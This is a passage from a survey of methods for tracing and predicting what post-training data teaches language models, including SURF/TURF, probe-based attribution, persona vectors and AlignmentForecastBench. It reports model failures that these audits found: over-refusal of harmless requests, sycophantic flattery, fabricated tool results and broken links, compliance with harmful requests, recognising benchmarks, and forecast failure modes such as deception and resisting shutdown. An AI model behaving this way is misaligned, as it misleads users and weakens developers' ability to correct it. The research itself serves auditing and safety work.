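Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained without each group. The predicted effects, summed over the examples in each group, were often much too small but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. They can therefore help an auditor decide which groups to test first. The models were logistic regressions, though, which have a single best solution, and Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the pattern does not hold even for such simple models.

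Evidence on language models is more mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small models on controlled splits of the data to test whether "influential" examples had properties relevant to the output. On average they did, but some did not directly contain the property. An auditor who looks for an obvious copy of the behavior among the top examples may therefore dismiss some that matter.

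The choice of *f* matters too. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that the ordinary words making up most of a long harmful response obscure the signal from the harmful part. In one test they hid 97 unsafe examples among about 41,700 others. They used a safety classifier and human checks to find a few of the unsafe examples, then searched for training data with similar gradients instead of tracing a harmful output. This method finds more examples of a problem the auditor can already partly recognize, so it is less useful for unexpected behavior.

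### SURF: finding the failures

Murray and colleagues don't use gradients. They call post-training "chunky" because developers assemble the data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behavior, and a model can learn to associate that behavior with an incidental feature of the chunk. Their first tool, SURF, searches for the resulting failures and requires only the ability to prompt the model.

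The auditor writes a rubric that describes a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF then draws up to five attributes at random from a large list, such as "asks for a yes/no answer" and "is about physics", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the response from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. After about 360 prompts, SURF keeps the highest-scoring ones and gives each attribute *a* the weight

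$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j \,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where *s*<sub>j</sub> is the score of a kept prompt and *A*<sub>j</sub> is its set of attributes. If the yes/no attribute belongs to two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80, its weight is 170. An attribute that belongs only to a prompt with a score of 20 is then 8.5 times less likely to appear in the next round. SURF repeats this for up to 20 rounds, usually in 15 separate runs, because each run tends to settle on a different kind of prompt.

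Murray and colleagues ran SURF on models that were current in late 2025. The table gives the share of SURF's 75 final prompts that produced a violation, for four of the five behaviors they tested.

| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring a user's distress or other needs | Contradicting a correct user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
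| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |

A search selected these prompts for causing failures, so the percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Murray and colleagues also reworded the most effective prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 responses to every version. The failure rates dropped only slightly, which suggests that the failures depended little on exact wording.

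Some triggers are oddly narrow. Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?". A person would be unlikely to guess which of the two to test. SURF is also limited because its attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts and someone has to think of the failure before writing the rubric.

### TURF: matching a failure to a trigger

The second tool, TURF, needs the training data, which is why Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3. In advance, a language model writes ten short attributes for every training prompt and ten for every response. TURF sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same thing. Given a prompt that caused a failure, it then works in four steps:

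1. **Describe what went wrong.** One language model lists ten attributes of the bad response without seeing the rubric. Another, which does see it, picks those most responsible for the failure.
2. **Search the training responses.** For each chosen attribute, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the dataset.
3. **Count the prompts.** It looks up the prompts behind those matches and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes appears.
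4. **Pick the trigger.** Among the attributes of the failing prompt, it returns the one whose cluster has the highest count.

The first language model works without the rubric because one that sees it tends to return useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to formally worded questions that had nothing to do with programming. TURF traced this to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 retrieved matches. That count is hard to interpret alone, because most prompts in the data might be formal. A word count is more convincing. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

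The count was only 212 for the model's habit of crediting the Allen Institute with other companies' models. Questions about who created an AI model triggered this habit, and Murray and colleagues attribute the low count to the dataset having only 220 identity prompts. Ranking suspected groups by raw count would therefore place small ones low on the list, even though this one was large enough to change the model.

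Murray and colleagues also tested some triggers by adding them to new prompts. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of its responses call a Python algebra package. Tülu 3 cannot run the package, so it makes up the results. When LaTeX was added to other mathematics problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3's use of the package increased by 50% and its accuracy fell.

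In another test, the researchers reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. The model's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed. These tests show that the format affects Tülu 3's behavior. The contrast with Qwen2 suggests that the training data is the cause, but confirming which part is responsible requires changing the data.

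### Retraining Tülu 3

Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of the roughly 250 demonstrations that correct false claims about inventions, along with varying numbers of new examples that accept a true claim. Removing the corrections made the models less likely to reject true claims, as did keeping them and adding the new examples. Every version still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time, so developers could fix the side effect while keeping the intended behavior.

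The 250 examples belong to coconot, a larger dataset of roughly 11,000 prompts that train the model to push back against users. When Murray and colleagues removed the rest of coconot, the models rejected fewer true claims at any given number of invention examples. The wider dataset made the model more inclined to object in general, and the invention questions supplied the specific format. An audit that removed only one of the two groups would therefore underestimate their combined effect.

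They also determined where models had learned the phrase "I hope it is correct", a question Jiang and colleagues had left open. The phrase is in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93% of those with a certain two-part format. Models trained on the same data with the phrase deleted never used it, so it did not come from pretraining.

These retraining runs covered only supervised fine-tuning. In the released versions of Tülu 3, later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the learned behaviors and weakened others, but eliminated none of those that Murray and colleagues tracked. They could not predict which behaviors would strengthen and which would weaken.

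### Comparing changes inside the model

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri trace a behavior that OLMo 2 7B acquired in preference training. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request but usually complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words".

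Their method compares two differences in the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal activity. Writing *ā* for the average activations over a response, the score for a preference pair is

$$\cos\big(\bar a_{\text{after}} - \bar a_{\text{before}},\;\; \bar a_{\text{preferred}} - \bar a_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

The score for each training pair compares two differences. The first, called the probe, is the difference between the model's responses after and before preference training, averaged over 150 harmful prompts with formatting instructions. The second is the difference between the two responses in the pair. The score is close to 1 when both differences point in the same direction, meaning that the pair rewards the kind of change that occurred. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests with detailed instructions, in which the preferred response complied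 and the other refused.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the preference training:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse mathematics |
| Remove all pairs with a response from four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

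Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the behavior more than removing random ones, so the smaller dataset alone does not explain the reduction. The ranking also outperformed a gradient-based ranking and a language model's ranking at about a tenth of their cost, but those two did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

The larger reductions are not necessarily better evidence about the cause. Swapping labels removes the original training signal but also trains the model to refuse on 30,000 pairs, which may account for some of the 78% reduction. Removing four source models deletes many more pairs than the first method. If all 20 models had contributed equally, it would delete about 37% of the dataset, compared with 8%.

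Xiao and Aranguri noticed the behavior while looking through a public collection of chatbot conversations, not by using this method. They later tried to find such behaviors automatically by comparing random prompts with random training pairs and clustering the similarities. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, both with and without formatting instructions. In one of them, most of the associated training pairs favored refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned. The clustering revealed a general increase in compliance with harmful requests, but they do not claim that it would have identified the formatting trigger without further analysis.

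### Tracing a concept instead of a response

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the influence formula but changes *f* from the probability of one response to a measure of how strongly the model's activity points in a direction that represents a concept, such as "evil" or flattery. The direction can be a sparse autoencoder feature or one learned from examples.

Kowal and colleagues compared the ordinary influence formula with the version that uses an "evil" direction. They tested both on a fine-tuned model's answer to a question about revenge, which recommended buying a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks and privacy law in passing. They grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder features and added up the influence of each group. The top groups under the ordinary formula concerned topics such as legal terms and tax relief. When they used the "evil"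 direction, the top groups concerned oppression, crime and conspiracy theories, and came mainly from the harmful part of the data. The second list is much more useful to an auditor trying to find out why the model gave malicious advice.

Two shortcuts skip most of the calculation. Projection Difference compares each training response with the one the model would have written, and measures the difference along the concept's direction. Vector Filter only measures how strongly the training example activates the concept. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Vector Filter 57. The full method would take about four weeks to process the 2.1 million demonstrations in the Olmo 3 recipe on the same hardware.

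Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining lowered the model's "evil" score on every dataset, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. The shortcuts worked well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on flawed math solutions, because wrong arithmetic does not resemble evil text. An auditor looking for an unexpected side effect is likely to face this harder case.

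Vector Filter, the method that needed the least computation, did best on a dataset of real conversations. It selected the 5% of examples that looked safest, and a model trained only on these scored as well on instruction following as one trained on the full dataset. Its harm score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on the full dataset and 0.5 before fine-tuning. Because harm was already so rare, the result is stronger evidence that most of the data was unnecessary than that the method had found the cause of the harm.

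Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got less encouraging results with ordinary fine-tuning data. They looked for the examples that teach a model to say it cannot answer an unanswerable question. In four language models, they selected 2.5% of the data by influence score and either deleted those examples or doubled their weight. Neither intervention had a reliable effect, and some changes in behavior were in the wrong direction. The results probably differ partly because half the examples in Kowal and colleagues' data were harmful by design, whereas many ordinary examples may each contribute a little to a model's tendency to say it cannot answer.

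Rewriting the selected responses worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with admissions of ignorance, the models declined more unanswerable questions. Rewriting random examples had a smaller effect. Developers can therefore use influence scores to find where a correction would be most effective. But the rewritten responses train the models to admit ignorance, which the originals did not, so the experiment does not establish that the original examples caused the behavior.

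### An audit of preference labels

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for bad labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. They started from the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. A training example's Shapley value is the average improvement in the model from adding that example to every possible subset of the others. Computing this for *N* examples takes on the order of 2^*N* training runs.

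Song and colleagues replaced training with prompting. For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts and showed them to a language model one at a time as a worked example. They then measured the change in the log-probability of the human label:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If a neighboring example lowers the probability of the recorded label from 0.8 to 0.4, the change in log probability is −0.69. A strongly negative average means the label conflicts with the labels of similar prompts. A strongly positive average is also suspicious, because it usually means the model found the label very unlikely until it saw the examples. Scoring the whole dataset took less than ten GPU-hours.

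Song and colleagues flagged the most extreme 8,500 pairs and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each with its most contradictory neighbor. Gemini judged the flagged label wrong in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs, and the audit found 3,873 flawed records in total. The random pairs provide a baseline, since a judge that is quick to find fault would report many errors in any sample. On the test data, they also had two other language models judge the pairs, and all three models agreed on only 48% of them, so the exact number of errors is uncertain.

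They then trained a model on the original data and on three corrected versions:

| Training data | Accuracy, original test labels | Accuracy, corrected test labels | Accuracy on 142 reversed test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% |
| Confirmed errors repaired | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, with no judge | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% |

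The gains are small, and the run with confirmed errors deleted used an earlier version of the training software. The largest improvement in the last column, 3.5 points, amounts to five of the 142 cases. Song and colleagues also ran the last fifth of training with five random seeds, and every run on repaired data scored higher on the reversed labels than every run on unchanged data. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the runs shared most of their training. No version deleted the same number of pairs at random, so the small benefit of deleting all flagged pairs could come partly from the change in the size or mix of the data.

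Song and colleagues warn that deleting contradictory examples could remove rare but legitimate topics. A prompt on an unusual subject has no close neighbors, so the examples shown with it concern something else and may lead the model to the wrong answer. A correct label then looks contradictory. To prevent this, they give each prompt a uniqueness score, calculated by dividing the number of prompts that count it as a neighbor by 15 and subtracting the result from 1. They never delete a prompt that scores above 0.9. This rule protected the most isolated 1.5% of prompts and exempted only 39 confirmed errors from deletion.

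With 15 neighbors, this rule covers only prompts that appear in at most one other prompt's neighbor list. If a legitimate topic has eight prompts that are all neighbors of one another, each has a uniqueness score of 0.53 or lower, so the rule does not protect it, even though more than half of its neighbors come from other topics. A small subgroup could therefore be more likely to be deleted than a single odd example.

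The audit also cannot be expected to find a group whose labels agree with one another. Tülu 3's false-invention examples were correct and consistent, and the labels of neighboring examples would have agreed with theirs.

### What counts as causal evidence

*GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines a group's influence as the difference between a model trained on all the data and one trained without the group. By that standard, finding a pattern in the data does not show that it influenced the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) searched for the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed an OLMo model's weights. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sampled training examples, but none of the directions it found related to that content.

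An attribution score is not enough either, because the methods disagree. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compared several methods on a planted behavior that appeared in 80.9% of tests. Removing the top 10% of examples chosen by the best method lowered the rate to 5.3%, almost the same as removing the planted examples themselves (5.0%). Three other methods picked out few of the harmful examples, and removing their choices left the rate near its original level. An auditor who used only one of those three methods might have concluded that the data was not responsible.

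A removal test also needs a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen examples, since removing any data shortens training or changes the balance of the data. Ideally, the random examples come from the same sources and have similar lengths to the removed group. Otherwise, an auditor who removes a group of long responses may learn only that long responses affect the behavior.

Two training runs on identical data can produce different models if the starting parameters or the order of the examples differ. Suppose an unwanted behavior appears in 30% of responses when a suspect group is in the training data and 25% when it is removed, and that the rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs. With one run of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, so the 5-point drop could easily be chance. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error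 is 1.8 points, and the same drop would be convincing. Attribution scores also vary between runs. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from three common methods changed considerably when only the order of the data changed.

Meeting this standard takes a lot of computation even for small models. To measure the effects of 50 individual examples on GPT2-small, a language model from 2019, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds. For each seed, it trained the model once on all the data and 50 times with a different example left out, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting parameters and example order, which removes much of the noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) used 40 seeds on a small image dataset and estimated how much of the remaining disagreement between predicted and measured effects was due to chance.

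Testing groups of examples is more manageable than testing single examples, because there are fewer candidates and the effects are larger. If the model could have learned the behavior from either of two groups, removing only one may change little, so the auditor has to remove both before ruling them out.

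## Using a model's internal features to predict what a dataset will teach, 2025–2026

An auditor can run a dataset through a model before training on it and measure which concepts are active inside the model as it processes each example. If a concept is much more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, training will probably strengthen it. This method is used before training, whereas tracing starts from a behavior that a trained model already shows.

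Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that using a model's internal features is better than asking a language model to read the dataset, because reading the dataset gives only a guess about what the target model will learn. The result from internal features is still a prediction until someone trains the model.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Bhalla and colleagues later reused the recipe:

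1. A language model writes five pairs of instructions for the trait. One instruction in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite.
2. The target model answers the same questions under every instruction. With the 240 questions that Bhalla and colleagues used, this gives 2,400 responses.
3. A judge model scores how strongly each response shows the trait, and the researchers discard responses that did not follow their instruction.
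4. They average the model's activations over each remaining response.

The persona vector is the difference between the two sets of averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} h_i$$

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the average activation for response *i*, *P* is the set of responses that show the trait, and *N* is the set of responses that show its opposite. To score a training example, the auditor projects its activations *h* onto the direction *v*, computing *h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖. Chen, Arditi and colleagues used a measure called Projection Difference to compare the training responses with the model's own. Kowal and colleagues later adopted this measure for tracing.

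Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the trait's direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the activations for the training responses average (2, 3), their projection onto this direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. If the activations for the model's own responses to the same prompts average (2, 1), their projection is 2.0. The difference of 1.6 suggests that training will push the model towards the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that datasets with a larger difference tended to produce more of the trait after fine-tuning.

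The prediction depends on the direction keeping its meaning during training, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions from checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and added them to the activations of the finished assistant. Even directions from early in pretraining changed the assistant's traits.

A shift in activity after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 models, each fine-tuned to have a different trait. A drift shared by all of them made up about half the size of each model's shift, and models with opposite traits did not move in opposite directions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a model's position along trait directions while it trains. Some of the movement that this and similar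 methods measure may have nothing to do with the trait.

Persona vectors also cover only the traits an auditor thinks to test, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out. The paper used eight of them to compare two ways of writing training data that teaches the same false facts. Each vector had perfectly separated held-out examples of its trait, but only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two kinds of data for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The paper could not establish that this difference was a sign of the misalignment it was studying.

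### What preference datasets reward

Sparse autoencoders can produce a list of candidate concepts from the data itself. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied them to seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. The paper distinguishes measurable preferences (the ways the two responses to a prompt differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict which response people choose). For instance, a dataset cannot measure a preference for formality if both responses to every prompt are equally formal.

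Their method subtracts one response's text embedding from the other's and trains a small autoencoder on the differences. Each autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. As in HypotheSAEs, which some of the same researchers developed, a language model describes each feature and a regression estimates its effect. Here, the regression estimates the effect on a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length. Another model checks each description on 300 new pairs.

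In LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers who mix the two datasets would train a model on conflicting preferences.

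Some preferences are easy to misread. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. The examples suggest that the annotators disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the prompts. A model trained on these preferences could still learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

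Movva and colleagues tried to correct the safety problem in LMArena by flipping the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where people had voted against a refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels had 8.9% accuracy on safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the original votes had taught it to favor unsafe answers. Training on the corrected labels raised accuracy to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

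The features account for much of what people prefer, achieving on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They come from a general-purpose embedding model, so they would be the same whichever model a developer planned to train.

### How "Anatomy of Post-Training" compares groups

Bhalla and colleagues use the target model's own activity instead. Their main experiments use Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's demonstrations, trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the fine-tuned model's activity, and ran the preference pairs through the model and autoencoder. Because an autoencoder often splits one concept into many narrow features, they grouped related features into clusters.

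One version of the method starts from the prompts. A prompt cluster is a set of features that tend to be active in the same prompts, such as those related to physics questions. The pairs whose prompts activate the cluster most strongly form the group to examine. A response cluster is a set of features that tend to differ between preferred and rejected responses in the same pairs. Pair *i* gets a score for response cluster *R*:

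$$u_i = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g \in R}\frac{D_{i,g} - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

Here *D*<sub>i,g</sub> is the activity of feature *g* in the preferred response minus its activity in the rejected one, and μ<sub>g</sub> and σ<sub>g</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of that difference across the dataset. For example, if a cluster for praising the user has two features, and a pair's differences are 1.2 and 0.4 standard deviations above the dataset's means, the pair's score for that cluster is 0.8.

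The method then compares the average score inside the group with the average outside it:

$$\Delta = \bar u_{\text{in}} - \bar u_{\text{out}}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

where *s* is a standard deviation and *n* a number of pairs. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 200 are about physics. The average praise score is 0.49 for those 200 and −0.01 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both. Then Δ is 0.50, the standard error is about 0.057 and *z* is about 8.8. The auditor would predict that preference training will make the model praise people who ask about physics.

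The other version starts from a response concept and looks for the parts of the dataset that reward or penalize it. It sorts the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response people preferred. If the grouping used the preference labels, every group would favor some concept by construction, so testing for that would be circular.

In this version, a feature scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response only, −1 if this is true of the rejected response only, and 0 otherwise. A pair's score is the average over the features in the cluster. Comparing a group with the rest of the data is essential because longer responses activate more features. If preferred responses are usually longer, almost every concept will look slightly preferred throughout the data, so a group that averages 0.06 is not interesting when the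 rest of the data averages 0.05.

### The split-half check

With 512 groups and 814 feature clusters, there are nearly 417,000 combinations to compare. In the version that starts from response concepts, Bhalla and colleagues calculate Δ separately on the odd and even rows of the dataset and keep a combination only if both results have the same sign. They then rank the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two effects.

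For example, a combination with effects of 0.60 and 0.05 in the two halves would rank below one with effects of 0.28 and 0.26. The first has the larger average, but its effect nearly disappears in one half.

The sign check alone is a weak filter, because a concept with no real connection to a group will still have the same sign in both halves about half the time. Ranking by the smaller of the two effects does more to keep chance findings off the top of the list. Neither step deals with near-copies of the same prompt, which can fall into both halves and make a pattern look better supported than it is.

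### Predicted and observed changes

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the preference pairs with DPO. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each response concept had changed. For concepts across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). For changes specific to a kind of prompt, R² was 0.58.

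They attribute the lower figure partly to the rarity of the prompt groups, which often make up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. If each training step uses 128 pairs, a pair from such a group appears about once every eight steps, while every step contains many other pairs that may push the model's responses in a different direction. A strong pattern within a small group may therefore have little effect. Small groups also provide fewer prompts for testing, which probably makes measurements of the change noisier, and this noise would lower R² even if the predictions were right.

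For an audit of hidden subgroups, 0.58 is the more relevant figure. Dataset-wide changes are also the ones ordinary tests are most likely to catch. Goodfire quotes only the 0.9 figure in its announcement. The company has a financial interest in the result because its researchers developed the method and it is building the method into a commercial product, Silico.

Both figures also come from a favorable test. Its prompts came from the training dataset, and it used the same kind of features to measure both the prediction and the outcome. A behavior that those features do not capture would be missing from both and could not lower the score.

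### Weakened refusals

The method flagged many pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. In some, the prompt presented the request as fiction, such as a story about a world without ethics, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. Bhalla and colleagues then measured how often four models gave harmful responses on standard safety tests. They trained three on Dolci's preference pairs and the fourth, Tülu 3 70B, on its own preference data.

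They tried two main repairs. One removed the 5% of pairs that most clearly rewarded compliance over refusal. The other, reward shaping, changes the reward itself:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

where *s* measures how strongly a response expresses a concept. A positive λ discourages the model from learning the concept, and a negative λ encourages it. Here they used a negative λ to encourage refusals.

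| Model | Harmful responses before preference training | After ordinary preference training | With 5% of pairs removed | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

The table shows the best setting of each repair, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results on a first attempt. Removing pairs gives better evidence about cause, because reward shaping adds a push towards refusal that was not in the original data. Reward shaping also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98.8% of such requests after ordinary preference training, 96.0% when the 5% of pairs were removed, and 84.4% after reward shaping.

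### Invented links, physics flattery and other narrow habits

The version that starts from prompts led to four narrower predictions, and all four behaviors increased after preference training. Bhalla and colleagues tested each with 100 prompts:

- **Invented links.** Many preferred responses to requests for resources on sensitive topics contained links. After training, the model produced far more links that did not work.
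- **Physics flattery.** The model became more likely to praise people who asked nonsensical physics questions. General tests of sycophancy showed little change, so they would not have revealed this.
- **Odd fan fiction.** One group of pairs rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish.
- **Recognizing tests.** The model became better at naming a benchmark from its description, which could make its test scores harder to interpret.

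| Behavior | Before preference training | After | After, with suspect pairs removed | After, with the best reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links that did not work | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise in physics answers (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | not reported | 1.80 |
| Fan-fiction score (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 to 3.91 | not reported |
| Benchmarks named | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |

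The repairs mostly failed. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the preferred response undid only about 15% of the increase in broken links. Reward shaping undid 44% of the increase in physics praise, but only the reduction in broken links was statistically significant.

These results also weaken the case that the flagged pairs caused the behaviors. Removing the fan-fiction group left the score slightly higher, and a keyword filter barely lowered it. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar stories in the demonstrations from the earlier training stage. They suggest that other preference pairs, perhaps ones that reward fan fiction in general, amplified a habit the model already had. An auditor who examined only the preference data would have predicted the right behavior but would not have fixed it by removing the suspicious group.

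The four cases also do not show how often the method's leads are wrong, because Bhalla and colleagues chose them from among the most interesting and egregious findings.

Correlated concepts also interfered with other repairs. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often also used fewer emojis and tables. Repairs based on autoencoder features were more precise but reduced the target formatting less, possibly because each feature covered only some of the contexts where that formatting appeared.

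### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in about 87,000 demonstrations and 13,680 preference pairs to test the repairs on a known problem. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the trained model did in about half its responses to one set of test prompts. All four repairs made goblin mentions much less common. Token filtering, which ignores individual words during training, worked well for goblins but less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence.

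As the paper describes it, the test is better evidence that Goodfire's method can fix a planted problem than that it can find one, though Goodfire presents it as proof of both. The researchers repaired the model using a direction computed from responses written with and without goblins, so they already knew what to look for. In a test of discovery, an auditor who did not know about the goblins would examine the dataset, and the researchers would measure how high the goblins ranked among the auditor's findings.

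### What the features leave out

On Dolci's preference pairs, the autoencoder reproduced 83% of the variation in the model's activity, and the audit cannot detect any concept in the remaining 17%. The version that starts from response concepts also sets aside the 5% of pairs with the least feature activity (12,993 pairs), and by default its viewer hides feature clusters with fewer than ten members.

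The 1% threshold can also make the method miss brief habits. A feature that responds to a single word is active on only 0.33% of a 300-token response, so the method counts it as absent. A model could therefore learn to mention a goblin once per answer, much as OpenAI's models did, without this version of the audit detecting any difference between the preferred and rejected responses. The version that starts from prompts can use a feature's peak activity instead, which would detect a single mention. But it compares each group with the rest of the data, so it can find the habit only if the mentions are more common for some kinds of prompt than for others.

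## Language models that read a dataset and forecast its effects, 2026

An auditor can show a dataset to a language model and ask what training on it will do. This is simpler than predicting side effects from internal features, and it also works for closed models, whose internal activity the auditor can't record. Goodfire objected that this gives only a guess about what another model will learn. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how good such guesses are, and their results appear at first to conflict.

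Language models can already forecast some aspects of training. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave them the settings and the first 20% of a training run. The strongest model predicted the rest of the loss curve at least as well as the best curve-fitting method. But a loss curve only shows how fast a model is learning, so predicting it doesn't reveal which habits the model will pick up.

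### What AlignmentForecastBench asks

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 17 target models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy, deception and resisting shutdown. Each question asks how likely it is that training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode meaningfully more common.

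Each dataset has 1,000 examples. Ten datasets each teach one failure in one field, such as business advice that flatters the user or medical answers with invented statistics. GPT-4o wrote these answers, and GPT-5 kept only the ones that showed the flaw but would probably not be flagged by a safety reviewer. Six more datasets contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real post-training collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and most of them include flawed examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

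To find out what actually happened, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the target models and tested them before and after. The test for each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions with exactly one misaligned option, and each model answers every question 20 times. A failure "emerges" if the model chooses the misaligned option significantly more often after training and the average increase also exceeds a threshold:

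$$\tau = \hat\mu + K\hat\sigma$$

Here μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the increase when the same model trains on the six harmless datasets. *K* is set for each model so that harmless data crosses the threshold no more than about 5% of the time. For example, if harmless training raises a model's rate of deceptive answers by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and *K* is 2, only an increase of more than 1.3 points counts. Without the threshold, a half-point increase could be statistically significant even if it hardly mattered in practice.

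The main test pairs the five most capable target models with nine datasets. It has 426 questions, and the failure emerged in 95 of them (22%). The forecasters that Chen and colleagues trained for the task had seen no results from these models or datasets.

### Asking frontier models directly

Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts mainly by AUROC and Brier score. AUROC is another name for AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

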